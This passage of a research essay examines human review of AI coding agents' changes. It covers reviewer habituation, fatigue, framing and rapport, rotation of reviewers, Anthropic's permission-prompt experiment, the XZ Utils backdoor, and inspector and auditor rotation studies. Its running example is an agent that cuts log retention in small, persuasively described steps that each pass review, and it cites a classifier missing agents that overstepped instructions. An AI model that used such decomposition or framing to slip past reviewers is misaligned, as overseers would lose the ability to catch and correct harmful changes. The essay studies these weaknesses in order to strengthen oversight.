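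Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer can reasonably relax. Suppose a reviewer has approved 50 changes from an agent and later learned that all were sound. If 5.8% of the agent's changes were faulty, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore makes a fault rate well above 6% unlikely, but can't rule out one of 3% or 4%. Such a rate may be acceptable for corrections to a help page but far too high for changes to security settings.

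The reasoning also assumes that faults come to light. None of the cuts to the server logs caused visible trouble, so each would have given the reviewer another reason to trust the agent, even though only 28 days of logs remained after eleven of them. Trust based on the quality of individual changes can be rational and still be the wrong guide to whether many changes together cause harm. Whether the reviewers on GitHub relaxed for good reasons therefore matters less for decomposition than it first appears.

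The best response to a decline in scrutiny depends on its cause. If reviewers have become careless, a fresh reviewer may restore scrutiny. If they have learned something true about the agent, a fresh reviewer will raise objections that the previous one had rightly stopped raising, and the organisation would do better to keep the experienced reviewer and add a check on the running total of changes.

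### The language of the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) re-examined whether scrutiny had declined. It used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, and found the same rise of 6.1 points. This agreement shows that the calculation holds up, but it isn't an independent replication.

The new part is an analysis of 10,104 inline comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang expected habituated reviewers to write more formulaic ones, and measured four things:

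- how varied the vocabulary was
- how unpredictable the words were
- how often a comment referred to specific code, such as a file or a line
- whether it asked a question or called for some action

None of the four measures declined significantly as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both the first and last tenths of reviewers' histories. So the reviewers commented less often, but their comments were as specific as before. We would expect this of attentive reviewers who find fewer faults, but it doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer who skims may still write a good comment on the one problem they happen to see. Half of the comments also had 11 words or fewer, which left little text to analyze.

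Yu, Liu and Zhang did find a change using a different method. They used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that a reviewer's late comments differed more from the early ones than chance would produce. But someone who reviews the login page in March and the payment system in June will write about different things, even if they are just as careful. The researchers also concede that they cannot rule out improvement in the agents as an explanation, and they consider the rate of defects found after merging the cleanest test.

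### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with a known right answer. It tested how carefully people respond when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission to run a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

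143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

On a normal curve, a fall from 17% to 5% is a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, the same size as the shift at which the continuing reviewer in the model lost their advantage. This shows little more than that a loss of that size is plausible, because each tester faced one blatant command and had no weak evidence to add up.

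The low initial catch rate may matter more than the decline. Even if swapping testers after 50 requests had fully restored attention, the catch rate would have risen only from 5% back to its initial 17%, and testers would still have missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

Anthropic published these numbers to support making auto mode the default. In auto mode, an automated classifier judges the agent's actions in place of the user, and Anthropic reports that this classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives less favorable results. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic called it arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully.

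The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. People who guard their own servers would probably catch more. This weakness affects the overall 13.6% more than it affects the decline within a session. The decline is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

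Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, early or late. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that without such figures, a falling detection rate can't show whether people have become less attentive or only more lenient. A reviewer who no longer takes in the command needs rest or a simpler display, whereas one who sees the danger and approves the command anyway may need a firmer rule about when to refuse.

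Permission requests strain attention more than pull requests do. Claude Code users may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they are evidently still willing to push back when judging a larger piece of work. A pull request includes a description and a complete set of edits, which arguably makes it more like a plan than like a single command. The drop to 5% may therefore overstate what happens in code review.

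### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Data on ordinary use complicate the picture further. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where Claude stops.)

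Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the number of approvals is a misleading measure of oversight, because someone who approves everything in advance may be paying closer attention than someone who clicks through every request.

Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. New users start with settings that require manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the option. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

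More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more harm. In about a third of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching and interrupting also works badly against decomposition, because a user watching for something to go wrong sees nothing wrong with a cut from 81 days to 73. An organisation that requires a person to approve every change can't let its reviewers use this method, because it relies on automatic approval.

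Interviews suggest that people relax their checking both deliberately and without noticing. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One said that they would not use the AI's output directly for a high-priority task. Other accounts pointed to lapses that the person hadn't noticed at the time. Reviewers who choose to check less can explain why, and an organisation can discuss with them whether the log settings deserve more care. The organisation also needs some outside check, because reviewers can't report lapses they haven't noticed.

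### Fatigue within a session and habituation over months

Anthropic's experiment covers a single working session, while the GitHub study covers weeks or months. Both could be taken as evidence that reviewers wear out, but the remedies differ for the two timescales.

Psychologists have studied declining attention within a session since the 1940s, when radar and sonar operators began to miss enemy craft within half an hour of starting a watch. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of this research, describes an early experiment in which people responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, but improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* also treats the benefit of breaks as established.

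Breaks don't always restore attention fully. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, participants watched for targets during three ten-minute blocks, took a break and then did a fourth. They were still worse at picking out targets in the last block than in the first. Even so, an organisation whose reviewers become less attentive after 50 requests should try a pause, shorter sessions or fewer requests before it changes who does the reviewing. Having a colleague take over for the afternoon would also help, but the original reviewer might have recovered by the next morning.

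Tiredness of this kind can't explain the GitHub results very well. Those reviewers had slept and taken weekends off between their early and late reviews, yet their approval rate still rose. If the rise reflects habituation, ordinary breaks did not undo it, and this is the best argument for rotation. If the rise reflects a growing backlog, rotation would not help for long, because a replacement who inherits the same queue will soon be under the same pressure. The organisation would then need more reviewers or fewer changes to review.

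Yu and colleagues recommend rotation policies that keep any one person from reviewing too large a share of agents' changes, along with audits of long runs of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish more carefully between remedies. They propose enforced breaks to counter fatigue, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They use "rotation" to mean moving a person between tasks, or between working with AI and without it, to counter the effects of prolonged exposure. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, so that a missed error can trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues drew these proposals from research on automation and did not test them.

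A colleague rotated in as a reviewer has not judged the earlier changes in the sequence, but may have approved hundreds of changes from the same agent elsewhere in the company. In the GitHub study, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. The sample is small, with only 75 pairings of a reviewer and an agent, but the result suggests that a more approving attitude may carry over from one agent to another. If so, rotation in a team where everyone reviews AI-written code all day could replace one habituated reviewer with another.

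None of these studies tested whether replacing the reviewer restores the ability to detect faults. The GitHub data suggest that someone new to agents' work would approve fewer changes at first, but they might not catch more faults, since they may refuse harmless changes simply because they look unfamiliar. A direct test would plant known faults in a long run of changes and randomly assign reviewers to carry on, take a break or hand over to someone else. It would then count the faults each group caught and the harmless changes it refused. The nearest existing comparison is between factory inspectors' repeat visits and visits by a new inspector.

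## How the proposer's account and personal rapport influence reviewers

Even a rested, attentive reviewer can approve a harmful change because the proposer described it persuasively or because refusing would have been awkward. The first influence is framing, and the second is rapport, the goodwill and trust that build up between a reviewer and a proposer.

Framing and rapport are easy to confuse because both end in an approval. Framing affects what the reviewer notices, so the reviewer of the log settings sees a sensible saving and has no doubts. Rapport makes it harder to act on a doubt. A reviewer may think that 59 days of logs is rather short but approve the change anyway, because the agent has been helpful for months and the colleague who gave it the task is waiting. Replacing the reviewer ends the personal relationship at once, but the new reviewer reads the same descriptions and is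 exposed to the same framing.

### From the description to the checks

Even a true description of a change can determine which checks seem relevant to a careful reviewer. Suppose the agent describes a cut in how long servers keep logs as "trim unused logs to reduce storage costs". The reviewer treats it as a storage change and asks whether the setting controls log retention, whether the cut will free disk space, and whether it could break the nightly backup. The answers are all reassuring, but the reviewer never asks how far back the security team's investigations reach, because nothing in the description suggests investigations.

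People who check AI-generated data analyses seem to work in a similar order. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who first asked what the tool had done and then, if something looked off, asked whether the result made sense. When a description neatly accounts for every line of the diff, reviewers are less likely to notice anything off, and so less likely to ask whether the change makes sense.

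In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested whether explanations change what people catch. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by an AI model, which is a line of code that checks whether a result has the properties it should have. The programmers judged whether the assertion was correct, sometimes from the code alone and sometimes with a comment explaining the assertion in plain English. The comment either matched the assertion exactly or differed from it by adding a condition, leaving one out, or both.

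The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Programmers were less accurate when the comment left out a condition than when there was no comment (54.3% compared with 62.7%), but they were more confident (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99).

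An incomplete comment is the closest match to "trim unused logs", since it is true as far as it goes. Its harm is uncertain because each kind of comment received only about 144 judgements, so the 8-point difference in accuracy from the condition without comments could easily be chance. Accuracy was significantly lower only when compared with exact comments, and Kaufman and Murali did not correct that result for the number of comparisons they made. The rise in confidence is better supported. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that explanations can make reviewers surer without making them more accurate, and weaker evidence that they make reviewers less accurate.

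Ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the same task. In 31 of their 50 responses, they read the English text first and then checked it against the code. They started with the code in only seven. Participants in the main experiment took longer when they had a comment, about 112 seconds with an incomplete one against 94 with none, which also does not suggest that comments led people to skip the code.

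These were small textbook functions, and the comments explained what a line did, not why it was needed. A proposer's justification can persuade more easily, because a claim like "storage costs are rising" can't be checked against the diff. On the other hand, the programmers had no stake in the code and only a couple of minutes for each item.

### The pull of earlier approvals

Suppose a continuing reviewer has approved nine cuts and is now considering the tenth, from 35 days to 31. The reviewer has just learned that the security team often investigates break-ins that are two months old. That is a good reason to refuse 31 days, but it would have been an equally good reason to refuse 59 days and every setting since. To refuse the tenth cut for this reason, the reviewer has to admit that six earlier approvals were mistakes, and probably ask for the old setting back.

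The reviewer can more comfortably decide that a company should keep logs for at least a month. All nine earlier approvals happen to meet that limit, and 31 days does too. The reviewer can decide this honestly, since a month is a natural round number and nobody has told them that it is wrong.

The strength of this influence in code review is unknown. It could explain why repeat reviewers' approval rates rise on GitHub, but growing trust or a growing backlog could explain the rise equally well.

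A reviewer who rotates in has no earlier approvals of their own to defend, but may still defer to those of colleagues. If they start at the tenth cut, they see that three other people approved all the earlier ones, and the agent can truthfully describe the new cut as "in line with previous reductions". Refusing it would imply that those colleagues were wrong, and some of them may be more senior or know the servers better. This pressure to defer may well be weaker than the pressure to justify one's own past approvals, because people usually find it easier to question someone else's decision than their own. But it also gives the new reviewer an acceptable excuse not to think hard about the cut.

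### Goodwill towards an AI system

Among people, it matters who proposes a change. Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018) found that the merge rate was 12–19% lower for newcomers than for established contributors in all three software ecosystems they studied. Some of that gap may reflect rapport, though newcomers also make more mistakes. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the code the same and varied the supposed author. Participants were more likely to reject a pull request if they believed it came from a woman or an automated repair program rather than a man. Eye tracking also showed that reviewers look at information other than the code.

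Rapport makes it harder for a reviewer to refuse a change. Reviewers give a familiar contributor the benefit of the doubt, want to reciprocate the contributor's effort, and don't want to be known for holding everything up. An AI proposer can't produce all of these effects to the same degree.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of 128 usable answers about effort, 57% described reciprocity, with reviewers giving more time and explanation to contributors who had visibly worked on a change. When a change showed little human work, 45% described something closer to an audit. One respondent wrote that "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt."

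If this is typical, reviewers give an agent little credit for effort and don't worry much about hurting its feelings. That would weaken one of the usual arguments for rotation, that reviewers become too friendly with the people they check, when the proposer is an AI rather than a human.

Rapport still influences reviewers when the proposer is an AI agent, because an agent can easily supply some of what earns goodwill. When respondents rated what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82% gave high weight to a professional response to the first round of feedback. Rahman and colleagues argue that this is a good signal because responding well is hard without understanding the change. That reasoning holds for a person who has pasted in code they can't explain, but an agent that answers review comments itself can be prompt and courteous every time, whether or not the change is a good idea.

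Being agreeable can also cause an agent to lose reviewers' trust. Practitioners in the design study *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) complained that agents erode trust by sounding very sure of their solution, then reversing completely when a user challenges them. An agent that backs down this readily is at least easy to refuse.

A reviewer's fear of seeming obstructive comes mostly from the people behind a proposal rather than from the agent. If the agent proposes a cut in storage, refusing it holds up the colleague who assigned the task and perhaps a manager who is waiting for a smaller bill. Rotating reviewers helps if the current reviewer has become friendly with the colleague who runs the agent. It does little about pressure from the manager, who will be waiting for the next reviewer's approval too.

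### What reviewers say and what they do

Rahman and colleagues reported their results in two papers in October 2026. Both describe 261 responses with the same exclusions and breakdown by country, so they appear to draw on one survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The other paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), compares how respondents say they judge human-written and AI-written changes.

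| What respondents reported | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve on the strength of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

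The fall in reliance on explanations could be chance, but other answers suggest a similar shift. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they take. Understanding the intent from the description dropped from an average rank of about 3 for human-written changes to about 4 for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from about 6 to about 5.

People who really work like this should be harder to sway with a description, but their reasoning is only as independent as the expectations it starts from. A reviewer who reads "trim unused logs" before reasoning through all the critical cases will tend to think of cases about storage. They will feel, with some justification, that they reached the conclusion themselves.

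Descriptions can also influence what kind of change reviewers think they are looking at. In the survey, 73.6% of respondents were likely to accept low-risk cleanup written by AI without further explanation once the automated tests had passed, but only 5.4% were likely to accept AI-written changes to security-sensitive code on the same terms. A cut in log retention could be described as either. The survey told respondents which category each change belonged to, whereas at a real approval gate the proposer's description often suggests the category. The survey didn't test whether reviewers accept that suggestion.

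A good description may also get a change reviewed sooner. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, chosen by 64.9% of respondents, was a vague, generic AI-written description. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers on GitHub responded faster to changes with better-structured descriptions, though such descriptions didn't guarantee a merge. Simpler changes may be both easier to describe well and quicker to review, which could explain the faster responses.

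All the survey figures are self-reported. Respondents always saw the questions about human-written changes first, with the AI version on the same page, which encourages them to contrast the two. Most also had in mind changes that a person had submitted after prompting an AI. More respondents said that the prompter's expertise affects their trust (57.5%) than said the same of the AI tool's reputation (32.3%). When an agent proposes changes by itself, reviewers have no prompter to rely on.

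A controlled experiment gives less reason to expect reviewers to be especially cautious about AI-proposed changes. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed revisions labelled as human or AI work. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

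Reviewers say they are warier of AI-written changes, but there is little sign that this makes them catch more problems. The wariness may also fade with exposure. Survey respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and did not hold up in a comparison of exposure groups.

### Fresh reviewers and the proposer's summary

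Advocates of rotation can argue that the proposer's framing influences a new reviewer less. By the tenth cut to logging, a continuing reviewer has read nine descriptions about storage, speed, privacy and backups, and may have come to see logs mainly as a burden. A newcomer has not read these and might start by considering what logs are for.

A new reviewer has to learn about the system from somewhere, and the proposer's summary is at the top of the page, clear, up to date and written for this purpose. The alternative is to spend an afternoon reading old changes or asking around. Under time pressure, most reviewers will read the summary, and the less they already know, the more their understanding will depend on it.

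Newcomers also struggle to notice what a summary omits. Reviewers can catch some errors by reading the diff, but they can spot an omission only if they already know the missing fact. A reviewer who has heard the security team talk about two-month-old break-ins will notice that the agent never mentions investigations, while one who arrived on Monday will think the account is complete and reasonable.

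Short terms make this happen more often. With twelve changes and terms of three, a third of all reviews come from someone judging their first change in the sequence, compared with a sixth for terms of six. At each handover, someone may also ask the agent for an overview of its work so far, which lets it describe the whole history at once.

Some newcomers will ask questions because they know they are ignorant. But in the experiment on assertions, incomplete comments raised people's confidence, and a reviewer who feels well informed has no reason to ask. Research on decision aids supports the same concern. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that explanations increase people's reliance on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations are incorrect.

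The evidence on experience is mixed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites work in which beginners accepted generated code without validating it. Kaufman and Murali, however, found no sign that general programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions made people more accurate. That counts against the idea that experience protects programmers from misleading comments. It is weaker evidence about continuing reviewers, whose supposed advantage is knowing one particular system, because all the participants were new to the code they judged. If unfamiliar code is hard to follow in the same way as complex code, the experiment with 385 developers suggests that newcomers would let more errors through, but that is a guess.

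The objection is weaker when a continuing reviewer has learned most of what they know from the same agent. Nine months of the proposer's explanations can be worse than one summary, because by then the reviewer no longer remembers where a belief came from. Knowledge from other sources, such as the security team or the bare list of past settings, protects a reviewer. Continuing reviewers have had more time to pick it up, but fresh reviewers will have it only if the organisation provides it, ideally before they read the proposer's explanation.

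Rotation therefore has no clear advantage in limiting the influence of the proposer's framing. A new reviewer hasn't been influenced by the proposer's earlier accounts, but relies more on the current one.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known case of a contributor winning a gatekeeper's trust involved people, not AI, and took place in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In 2021 Lasse Collin was its only maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in. According to research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan worked as a diligent and effective contributor for over two years, eventually becoming a maintainer with commit access, which allows a contributor to add changes directly. They used that position to install a carefully hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected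 machines without logging in.

Both good work and social pressure influenced Collin. In 2022, soon after Jia Tan submitted a change to the project's mailing list, a participant nobody had seen before joined in and put pressure on him, according to an Ars Technica report that Schneier (2024) quotes in *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Slides by the security company Dubex (2024) reproduce part of Collin's reply. He wrote that he had not lost interest, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He added that he had been working with Jia Tan and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

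Collin's case shows both rapport and the fear of seeming obstructive. He had reason to be grateful for competent help, and a stranger was making him feel that he was holding the project back. An AI agent could build a comparable record of useful changes much faster because it submits more of them.

The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the public disclosure to 29 March 2024. Microsoft engineer Andres Freund had found the backdoor by accident while investigating slow logins, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

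Freund noticed that running software behaved oddly and traced the cause to XZ Utils. He wasn't reviewing changes to it, so his discovery doesn't show that a new reviewer reading the same changes would have stopped them. It is a good argument for having someone watch what a system does after approval, independently of whoever approves the changes.

A bad change can also get through when reviewers barely know the contributor. The report that Schneier quotes mentions the first known contribution from Jia Tan's account, made in 2021 to a different project, where the people in charge had no long relationship with the contributor. The change replaced one function with a less secure variant, and no one noticed at the time.

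The XZ Utils case doesn't show whether rotation or continuity is better, because the project had neither a rotation scheme nor an adequate second reviewer. Collin was unpaid, unwell and alone, and any of these could explain lax checking just as well as trust does. It is also a single case that became famous because the attack nearly succeeded, and people don't write timelines of projects in which a long-standing contributor turned out to be honest.

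The most damaging effect of trust in XZ Utils was that a contributor gained commit access and no longer needed anyone's approval to make changes. Similarly, after months of good changes from an AI agent, a reviewer could let it merge "routine" ones unreviewed. Once the agent has that permission, rotating reviewers doesn't help unless a new reviewer thinks to withdraw it.

A tired reviewer let the contributor whose work he had been checking take over as gatekeeper. An organisation that rotates its reviewers also chooses a successor at every handover, so it has to keep the proposer, and anyone acting for it, from influencing that choice.

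## What rotation did for factory inspections and financial audits

Researchers have barely studied handovers between reviewers of AI-written code, but factory inspectors and financial auditors have been replacing their colleagues for decades. In both jobs, the same person may return to an organisation for years or be replaced by someone new. Problems they missed can also come to light later, when a plant that passed inspection has to recall a product or a company has to correct accounts its auditor approved. The studies of repeat reviewers on GitHub had no comparable measure of missed problems.

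### Repeat visits to medical-device plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to plants that make medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied how well inspection results predict later recalls, and whether this depends on how often the investigator had visited the plant before. Their records covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

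They measured the recall hazard, which is roughly the chance that a plant has a recall in the next short period. A plant can have several recalls. Their Cox proportional hazards model starts from an underlying hazard that varies over time and estimates the factor by which each feature of a plant or an inspection multiplies it. For example, plants with more products have more recalls, so the model adjusts for the number of products when comparing first visits with repeat visits.

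An inspection ends in one of three verdicts: no action, voluntary correction by the plant, or official action by the FDA. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* estimates that plants needing no action had a recall hazard about a third lower than plants facing official action, so the verdicts did help predict recalls. But each further visit by the same investigator raised the hazard of the "no action" plants by about 17% relative to the others. After two or three repeat visits, a "no action" verdict no longer predicted a lower recall hazard.

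The hazard also rose with repeat visits whatever the verdict was:

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections | Recall hazard compared with a first visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |
| Fourth or later | 114 | not given separately |

A plant with a 10% chance of a recall in the months after a first visit would have about a 12% chance after a second visit and a 15% chance after a third. The third-visit figure is less reliable because only 285 inspections, or 6% of the total, were third or later visits.

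The number of earlier visits an investigator had made to a plant had no detectable effect on whether an inspection ended in official action, so the formal verdicts give little sign that investigators go easier on plants they know. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost a fifth in the odds of official action. Siemsen suggests in the press release that familiarity between an investigator and the plant's management lets the plant relax its standards. If he is right, the plants got worse and the investigators didn't notice, because a deteriorating plant should have received harsher verdicts.

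### Who gets the familiar investigator

The FDA didn't assign investigators at random. If it tended to send familiar investigators to troubled plants, repeat visits would come before recalls without causing them. Ball and colleagues therefore looked at what predicted repeat assignments. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection verdict predicted them. Plants with products that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market, got the same investigator more often, but the recall model adjusts for that.

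The rise of about 20% per visit also remained in a comparison of each investigator's repeat visits with their other visits, and it was slightly larger in routine inspections alone. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out that FDA managers acted on something they never recorded, such as a worry about a new production line.

Ball and colleagues also separated repeat visits by whether someone else had inspected the plant in between. In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also made the previous inspection, and the recall hazard rose by about 22% with each such visit. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between, and the hazard fell by about 40% per visit. Taken at face value, investigators who returned after a colleague's inspection did better than those new to the plant.

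A 40% reduction seems too large for a single intervening inspection to cause, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The result suggests that the harm comes from consecutive visits by the same inspector, and that knowing the plant may be an advantage after someone else has inspected it.

Ball and colleagues propose two policies based on this: rotation, in which no investigator inspects the same plant twice, and sequencing, in which no investigator inspects the same plant twice in a row. According to INFORMS, rotation could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. This projection from past records assumes that the whole association is causal.

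A rough check gives a smaller saving than 20%. If all plants had the same underlying risk, the extra 21% after second visits and 57% after later ones would account for only about 8% of recalls. The 20% figure could still be right if repeat visits cluster at plants with many recalls. Some evidence suggests they do, since an investigator's experience at a plant correlates weakly (0.17) with its recalls over the previous three years.

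Restaurant inspections show a similar pattern. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) used Florida records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. The difference is unadjusted, and violations are a weaker measure than recalls. Fewer violations over time may mean that conditions have improved, as Ball explained to Today's Medical Developments. A new inspector may also record trivial faults that a returning one has learned to ignore.

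### Compulsory handovers between audit partners

Many countries already require rotation in auditing by law. In the US, an audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the yearly check of a company's accounts, can lead one client's audit for five consecutive years and must then spend five years away from that client's audit. The audit firm can keep the client and appoint another partner.

In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors. Their sample covers 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them compulsory. They compared the same client's audits across the five years of a partner's term, looking for signs of poor work such as later corrections to the accounts, statistical indicators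 of manipulation, and faults that the PCAOB's or the firm's own inspectors found in the audit.

On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term or improve when a new partner took over. On at least one measure, accruals (the part of reported profit that depends on accounting estimates), the data were sufficient to detect a yearly shift as small as 0.07% of a company's assets. The journal version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, reaches the same conclusion.

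The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts in the two years after a handover. This may be a sign of the fresh look that supporters of rotation hope for, because a correction can be announced years after the error, and a new partner may be the one who finds it. The share of accounts that later needed correcting did not vary with the partner's time in the job.

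These results show no visible harm from five years with one client, but the sample contains no partners who stayed for fifteen years. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the five-year limit may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. The audit firms also put in the most hours during a new partner's first year, while the partner was learning about the client, and the hours fell steadily afterwards. Audit quality may have stayed level partly because of this extra work.

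By contrast, when a partner left before the five-year limit without an ordinary reason such as retirement, the client was more likely to have corrected its accounts and inspectors were more likely to have found faults in the audit. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, report the same link in a closely related sample. Firms apparently replace some partners because an audit went badly. A software company that uses its own records to compare teams that happened to change reviewers with teams that didn't could likewise blame the change for trouble that came before it.

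Other studies conflict. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, a study of compulsory handovers identified from company filings, also found no fresh-look benefit. Its only statistically significant result, which it describes as somewhat limited, was that misstatements may become more likely after a handover, particularly when the audit firm itself hasn't had the client for long. But Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found better audits around compulsory handovers in China.

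Lennox and colleagues had an unusually direct measure: audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors obtain to a company's draft accounts before publication. Most researchers see only the published accounts, which don't show the errors that auditors caught. This better measure may explain why their results differ from the US results. The setting may also explain it, since Gipper and colleagues argue that investors, inspectors and the threat of lawsuits already keep US auditors careful, which leaves less for rotation to improve.

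### What the outgoing partner does

The improvement in China came in the years just before and just after the handover, so the new partner's fresh perspective cannot fully explain it. Supporters of rotation say it also acts as a kind of peer review. A partner who knows a colleague will soon take over the files has a reason to put them in order and settle any doubtful points with the client.

The two mechanisms would work at different times in code review. Suppose reviewers of the log settings serve terms of three changes. A successor's fresh look can help only from the fourth cut onwards, when log retention has already fallen from 90 days to 66. Expecting a successor could help at the third cut, because the first reviewer knows a colleague will soon open the history and ask about the drop. This second benefit depends on the successor looking at earlier approvals as well as new diffs.

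An experiment with experienced auditors casts doubt on this second benefit. In *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn found that auditors put in less effort in the year before a compulsory handover. A high risk of outside inspection increased their effort, and it offset the decline when both conditions applied. Perhaps people who are about to leave expect someone else to deal with the consequences. The prospect of a successor may therefore make people either more careful or less careful, and the experiment suggests that the prospect of an inspection is a more dependable incentive.

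The apparent extra care before a handover may be partly due to extra staff. Gipper and colleagues found that for large, complex clients, partners' total hours rose in the final year of a term. They attribute this to "shadowing", in which the incoming partner follows the outgoing one before taking over. During that year, two partners know the client, and either might spot an error. It is unclear whether shadowing also explains the Chinese results.

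### When the auditor already expects dishonesty

The effect of rotation may also depend on a newcomer's initial assumptions. *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment that varied whether auditors had to rotate and whether they assessed managers' statements presuming honesty or dishonesty. Thomson Reuters reported that rotation improved audits when the auditor presumed honesty and made them worse when the auditor presumed dishonesty.

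Accounting Today's *Study Questions Impact of Audit Firm Rotation on Auditor Skepticism* reports that, among auditors who had to rotate, 64% of those who presumed dishonesty chose a low level of effort, compared with 53% of those who presumed honesty. Bowlin and colleagues attribute this seemingly odd result to newcomers' unfamiliarity with the client. Newcomers know few facts that would support either suspicion or trust, so they are less inclined to act on their initial assumption. As a result, suspicious newcomers check less and trusting ones check a little more.

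Bowlin and colleagues published a correction to the article in 2024, so the exact percentages call for some caution. If the pattern holds in code review, it weakens the case for rotation, because few practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues reported high initial trust in AI-written changes, which puts most of them nearer to the group for which rotation backfired. A newcomer with specific grounds for suspicion, such as a list showing that the log setting has fallen eleven times, might stay alert longer than one with only a general instruction to be wary.

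### Moral seduction

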